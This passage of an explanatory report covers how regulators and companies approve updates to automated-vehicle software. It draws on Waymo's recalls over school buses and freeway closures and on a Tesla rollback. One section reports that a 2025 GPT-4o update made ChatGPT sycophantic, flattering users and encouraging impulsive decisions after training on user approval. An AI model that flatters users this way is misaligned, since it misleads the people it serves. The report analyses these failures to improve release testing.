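The tests still have to include the right cases. If they measure detection of pedestrians at dusk but not of children in orange coats, a changed detector could stop detecting most of those children and still stay within the 7% limit.

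Repeated use can also weaken the limits. Suppose a particular kind of unacceptable detector has a 5% chance of passing the plan's tests. If the developers train 14 of these detectors and test each independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test pictures after a failure. It should also require a comparison between each new detector and the one the regulator originally approved. If the plan only allows each update to miss one percentage point more pedestrians than the last, five updates could raise the share of pedestrians missed at dusk from 7% to 12% without any single update breaking the rule.

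An envelope works best for changes that keep the same inputs, outputs and purpose. For the van, these include adding pictures of familiar kinds of roadworks, compressing the detector so it runs on a cheaper computer, or replacing a camera with a similar model. Nobody can fully specify the internal effects of these changes, but developers can decide beforehand what counts as a good result and collect many examples.

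Several other changes to the van do not fit well in an envelope. Allowing it to drive in snow changes its operating domain, and adding the label "trench" changes what the tracker receives. Teaching it to drive past cones where it used to wait is difficult because there is no acceptance limit to put in the plan until somebody decides when driving on is safe. A permanent change to the planner's priorities raises the same problem. Part of the original request to "handle roadworks better" could therefore go into an envelope, but the operator would have to settle the rest first.

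Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if its provider determined them at the initial assessment and documented them. The FDA's model gives more detail about the tests and acceptance criteria for such an exemption.

Some of these plans are also easier to carry out in medicine. A device that finds tumours in scans can often process the same stored scans before and after an update, and doctors' diagnoses can serve as the correct answers. Engineers can test the van's detector on stored pictures in the same way, but the plan for the van must also include tests of the whole vehicle. For a failure rate as low as one in a million encounters, the comparison calculated earlier would take 200 vans 51 days. Approving such a plan in advance removes the wait for an official decision, but collecting the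 evidence still takes just as long.

### How Waymo approves a release

Companies also have their own procedures for approving software. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe Waymo's approach in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. All nine authors work at Waymo, so the paper is not an independent evaluation.

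Waymo reviews each candidate release against 12 criteria. For example, it estimates collisions per million miles at different levels of severity and compares them with an adjusted rate for human drivers. It also checks whether predicted collisions have become more common than in earlier releases. Other criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, blocked traffic, and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. The criteria apply regardless of the technology inside the vehicle, so learned components get no separate treatment.

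Under this process, Waymo can start a review without first deciding whether a software change is significant, but it must decide how much old evidence to keep. Favarò and colleagues explain that reviewers combine tests of the candidate with data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant", and that the balance can depend on the scope of the changes. They give no formula for deciding which data remain relevant. For the van's retrained detector, reviewers would have to decide how many of the old detector's safe encounters still count. A substantial hardware change, such as a new set of sensors, can lead to additional reviews.

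Specialists responsible for each method report on the candidate release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve it. The board also approves the targets beforehand, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. No single criterion automatically outranks the others, and reviewers combine the results by judgement. Favarò and colleagues add that a single event has nevertheless blocked a deployment.

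Approval also covers how the company will release the software. The board can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the update gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. Staff then monitor whether the vehicles perform as predicted. This is a more developed form of limited deployment than the 2021 templates described, because the board decides on the release and its restrictions together.

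The paper omits the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. It also omits how many candidates the board rejected and how many regressions the review caught. A separate internal team prepares the safety case and questions the process, which should help expose weak assumptions but does not give the public independent evidence. Waymo's recalls show that even a thorough review can miss problems.

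### Who should decide whether a change is significant?

Requiring full re-approval after every change would prevent a developer from wrongly calling a change minor, but it would also delay safety fixes. Suppose the van's old detector causes the fleet to enter a closed lane once every ten days, and approval takes 60 days. The fleet would then enter a closed lane about six more times before the fix was approved. The delay might also discourage developers from fixing smaller problems.

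Releasing the new detector immediately could also cause harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it contains a regression that causes one failure in 100,000 pedestrian encounters. If it does and nobody notices, the full fleet, with 80,000 encounters a day, would have 48 such failures in 60 days. Given the 10% chance, the expected number is 4.8. Hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than entering a closed lane, so waiting might be better. But the operator would probably notice the failures and withdraw the detector well before 60 days, and a limited release would reduce the harm further. Re-approval prevents these failures only if the authority's tests can find the regression.

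The argument for skipping review is weaker when the operator can restrict the old software in the meantime. If the vans stay off streets with roadworks during the 60-day delay, they miss some deliveries but enter few closed lanes. Such a restriction helps less with a fault that could occur on any street.

Letting developers judge whether a change is significant is faster, and they know the system best. However, they have a commercial reason to call a change minor, and they rely on impact analysis, whose accuracy researchers have rarely measured. Outside audits can discourage careless decisions. Suppose a manufacturer classifies 200 changes as minor and is wrong about ten. An authority that checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of selecting at least one of the wrong ones. But the auditors may need to test the software again to recognise the mistake, since the paperwork could contain the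 same oversight as the original analysis.

Developer judgement with occasional audits seems reasonable for changes to written code that have narrow effects, such as a new stopping distance for cones. Retraining is different because the design gives little basis for deciding in advance that the effects will be minor. A sensible rule would treat every retrained safety-critical component as a significant change unless it stays within limits that someone outside the company has approved. Urgent fixes could get a faster review, with tight restrictions on where the vehicles drive until the remaining tests are complete.

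## What happened after changed software was released

In August 2025 Waymo changed how its robotaxis predict what other road users will do next. Some of the cars then began driving past stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign on its side, is extended. Waymo later had to explain the behaviour to regulators, so there is a public account of how the change caused it.

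### How a new prediction method affected stops for school buses

The account appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The report covers 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo supplied its contents.

Before August 2025, Waymo's cars already had features that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The new prediction method sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

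This fits the definition of a regression, although Waymo does not call it one, because Waymo writes that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. The fault also resembles what could happen in the delivery van, where retraining the detector can change which pedestrians the tracker discards even if the tracker itself is unchanged.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that contained the fault |
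| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
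| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report |

Waymo found the 22 September event by monitoring its fleet, and no police citation followed. It then took 56 days to install the fix in every affected car. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

In its report, Waymo does not state whether the prediction method is a learned component, what impact analysis its engineers did, or how many simulated school buses the release passed before it went out. Waymo also left the form's space for describing the cause blank. The prediction method is plausibly a learned component, because developers often train prediction software on recorded traffic, but this is an inference.

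The claim that more analysis would have caught the fault is also only an inference. An analyst tracing a new prediction method through a driving system would find that it could affect nearly everything that plans the car's movements, including the features for priority vehicles. Somebody would still have had to ask what those features do when a bus is supposed to stand still. A simulation of a bus keeping its stop arm out for a minute might then have revealed the fault, but only if it triggered the same wrong prediction. Waymo may have run such a test and passed it.

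The gradual release did not reveal the fault either, as far as the report shows. Several weeks passed between the software's release and its wide deployment, and Waymo lists no event from that time. The first cars to get the software may have met too few stopped school buses to expose the fault, since any small release can miss faults that appear only in uncommon situations. They may also have passed some stopped buses without anyone noticing.

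Other records do not fully match Waymo's account. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on the city's school buses filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so either at least seven of the filmed violations had another cause or the company and the school district counted differently. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. It does not give individual dates, but the August release cannot have caused any violations that happened before it.

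In October, Waymo had given reporters a different explanation for an incident in Atlanta, saying that the car had approached from an angle where the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible (ConsumerAffairs, *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*). That incident took place on 22 September, the date of the first event in Waymo's recall report. These may be two events, because the report does not name a city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas the Atlanta car reportedly stopped briefly. If they are the same event, Waymo changed its explanation within two months.

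### Violations after the fix

Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained to Waymo on 20 November that five violations had occurred after the company assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. These five violations do not show that the fix failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. All the violations filmed by then happened on or before 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November.

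The later violations are stronger evidence. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). CBS News also reported at least four violations between the update and late January (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The published figures for Austin up to January show 19 incidents before the fix and about four after it, so NHTSA evidently knows of others. Outsiders cannot check them because the agency treats the total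 as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period after the fix is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell from ten to three. If the fleet grew over that time, the rate per mile would have fallen even further. But there would still have been three incidents a month after a fix that was supposed to end the behaviour.

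Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement", and in November that it had received no citations since March. Koopman (2026) objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a material improvement is easier to achieve when a system starts out ten times worse than it needs to be. He does not offer the factor of ten as a measurement, but his objection is fair because Waymo claimed an improvement without publishing the rates before and after.

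At least one of the later violations involved a human mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes what happened. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who can advise the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

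The stop was correct, so this event may be unrelated to the fault Waymo fixed in November. It still shows why testers need to include the people who support a system. If a simulated agent always gives the right answer, the new software will pass a test of this scenario every time. An impact analysis confined to software would also miss the agent, even though a change that makes cars request help more often would give agents more chances to answer wrongly.

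The NTSB also mentions a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, but does not report that a person contributed to it. Its findings are preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, and the investigation was still open in November.

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company's cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers set a low standard. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the Austin district. If that is an annual figure, human drivers committed roughly 3,500 violations in the half of the school year in which Waymo's cars committed 23. The chief safety officer spoke of thousands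 of encounters a week across the country but gave no figure for Austin, so the comparison there depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. If the share was about one in 150, the two rates would be equal. At one in 50, Waymo's rate would be about a third of the human rate, and at one in 500 it would be more than three times as high.

Waymo could also have suspended service during the hours when students were getting on and off buses. The district asked it to do this, and a district spokesperson said that Waymo refused. Suspending service would have inconvenienced morning and afternoon passengers, but it would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause, including wrong answers from remote agents.

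### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo did restrict its service after a different failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It described this as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles and was still developing the final one when it submitted the report in May.

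An engineer can specify such a restriction before anyone can specify the software change that will replace it. The rule "do not drive on this road during heavy rain" can be written without predicting how a new detector will respond to water, but somebody has to know which roads will flood and when. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The pause suggests that the first restriction was too narrow.

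Waymo's 2026 recall over freeway construction zones is the closest real case to the request for a van that "handles roadworks better". In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars identify closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

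Waymo attributes the May events to its cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Because of the "and/or", the report does not show how many of the seven cars detected the zone and entered it anyway.

To address both causes, Waymo changed the software to recognise the zones better, to give them more weight against other hazards, and to slow down when the car might be in one. The last change is the easiest to describe beforehand, because it can only make the car slower. "Better" recognition and "more appropriate" priorities have the same gap in intent as the van operator's request, because they give a direction but no level that would be good enough. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

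Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three of them drove into an active closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway driving in other states too.

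The company submitted two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As with the school buses, the car moved off when it should have stayed still, but no published document traces the two faults to the same cause. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that Waymo finished the update for directed traffic on 6 November but was still working on the remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recalls.

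The November events show that the June remedy did not completely solve the problem. It may still have helped, but nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after it. The flood and freeway faults may not be regressions, because the cars may never have been able to handle these situations reliably. Both recall reports cover software going back to March 2022, and Waymo names no update that introduced either fault.

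California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The department's public statement does not specify how many closures the cars must pass without a mistake. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect new evidence with someone there to take over.

### A fault that a limited release exposed within hours

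In an older case, a limited release exposed problems quickly. On 23 October 2021 Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3, to customers in an early-access programme. Within hours drivers reported false collision warnings and needless automatic braking. Tesla restored the previous version on the affected cars the next day and began sending out a corrected one on 25 October. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries.

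Tesla traced the fault to a break in communication between two computer chips, which could happen when a car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks on one chip then ran less regularly than they should have, and the system calculated wrong speeds for nearby vehicles. This resembles the example in which the van's tracker computes a speed for a parked car and the planner brakes for it.

If Tesla's explanation is right, the problem did not come from what the networks had learned, so running the old and new networks on the same stored pictures would probably not have revealed it. Testers would have needed the actual chips and a car that had just been on standby. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the public trial at the time by saying that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in all conditions.

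The trial worked because the fault was common and obvious to the person in the driver's seat. A fault that appeared only at stopped school buses might have gone unnoticed for weeks in the same group of cars. Customers can agree to try unfinished software, but the trial also exposed people who had not agreed to it, such as drivers behind a car that braked for no reason.

### A release that passed its checks

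Recall reports rarely state which tests a faulty release passed. OpenAI published that information about a chat assistant, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said that its standard automated evaluations had looked good. It had also given the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It weighed the testers' remarks against the good scores, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

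OpenAI was less certain about the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them trained the model partly on whether users had clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" on its answers. OpenAI believed this had weakened another training signal that had limited sycophancy.

If so, the trial with users could hardly have exposed the fault, because people often like flattery. The trial measured something close to what the training had increased. A van's developers could make the same mistake by training the van to brake hard less often and then judging a limited release by its number of hard stops. The van could do well on that measure while braking too late for pedestrians, and the fault might not show until it hit someone.

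The testers' remarks were in effect a defeater, although they were not called one. OpenAI had no way to measure the doubt, so it gave more weight to the results it could measure. Passing the existing tests does not resolve a doubt about something those tests do not cover. Still, a tester's unease should not always stop a release, because testers also worry about changes that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely.

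### Faults that never reach the public record

These cases cannot show how often impact analysis, testing and limited deployment succeed, because a fault that a company catches before release normally produces no recall report. Suppose two companies each prepare 100 updates. At the first, ten updates contain a dangerous regression, and testing catches nine. At the second, one update does, and testing misses it. Each company then has one recall, although the first caught 90% of its regressions and the second caught none.

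Whether anyone notices a fault also depends on who records the cars' behaviour. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so the district could count violations and send the videos to the police. In a city without such cameras, the same behaviour might leave no record outside the company. NHTSA's first investigation began with media reports, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* reports that the agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

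Changes in attention can also distort a comparison over time. After October 2025, school districts, journalists and Waymo had reason to look for cars passing school buses. They may have recorded a larger share of the violations after the fix than before it, which would make the fix look less effective than it was. A company that monitors its cars closely can also look worse than one that does not. Waymo found its first known event without being alerted by a citation or a complaint. A company with weaker monitoring might have recorded the problem as starting with the first police ticket.

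The date and size of a recall can also mislead, because a company may file it after fixing the cars. In May 2025 Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) to NHTSA for 1,212 vehicles that had run software older than a November 2024 release. All 3,067 robotaxis in the school-bus recall also had the fix before the recall. The number of cars recalled therefore doesn't show how many were faulty on that date, and software used in a month without recalls may still have been faulty.

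Outsiders would learn more from a log of every release, including those the company rejected. For each release, the company could record which effects its engineers predicted, which regressions the tests found and which appeared only on the road. Researchers could then calculate how many regressions each step caught. Companies may object that the log would reveal trade secrets and could be used against them in lawsuits. They could give the log to a regulator in confidence, but then the public would have to rely on the regulator's reading, as it already does for the total number of school-bus incidents.

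### Crash rates of a fleet that keeps changing

Waymo updates its software often, and its crash figures are better than its list of recalls might suggest. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These figures are Waymo's own and depend on which human drivers and roads it chose for comparison.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company put more cars on the road. As a hypothetical example, a fleet that drives five times as far with a 40% lower crash rate has three times as many crashes.

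A falling crash rate is good evidence that frequent updates have not made the fleet more dangerous overall. It is weaker evidence about any single update, because the figures combine many software versions. Suppose a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers for ten months of the year, and a bad update doubles its injury crash rate for the other two. Over the whole year it still has 79% fewer, so someone who saw only the annual figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

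Individual crashes are just as hard to connect with updates. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle, causing minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, by Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Even if that comparison is right, it doesn't show whether the previous version of the software would have braked sooner. Waymo could investigate this by replaying the sensor recording through earlier versions and simulating whatever the recording doesn't cover.

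Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so even an accurate crash count would not include it.
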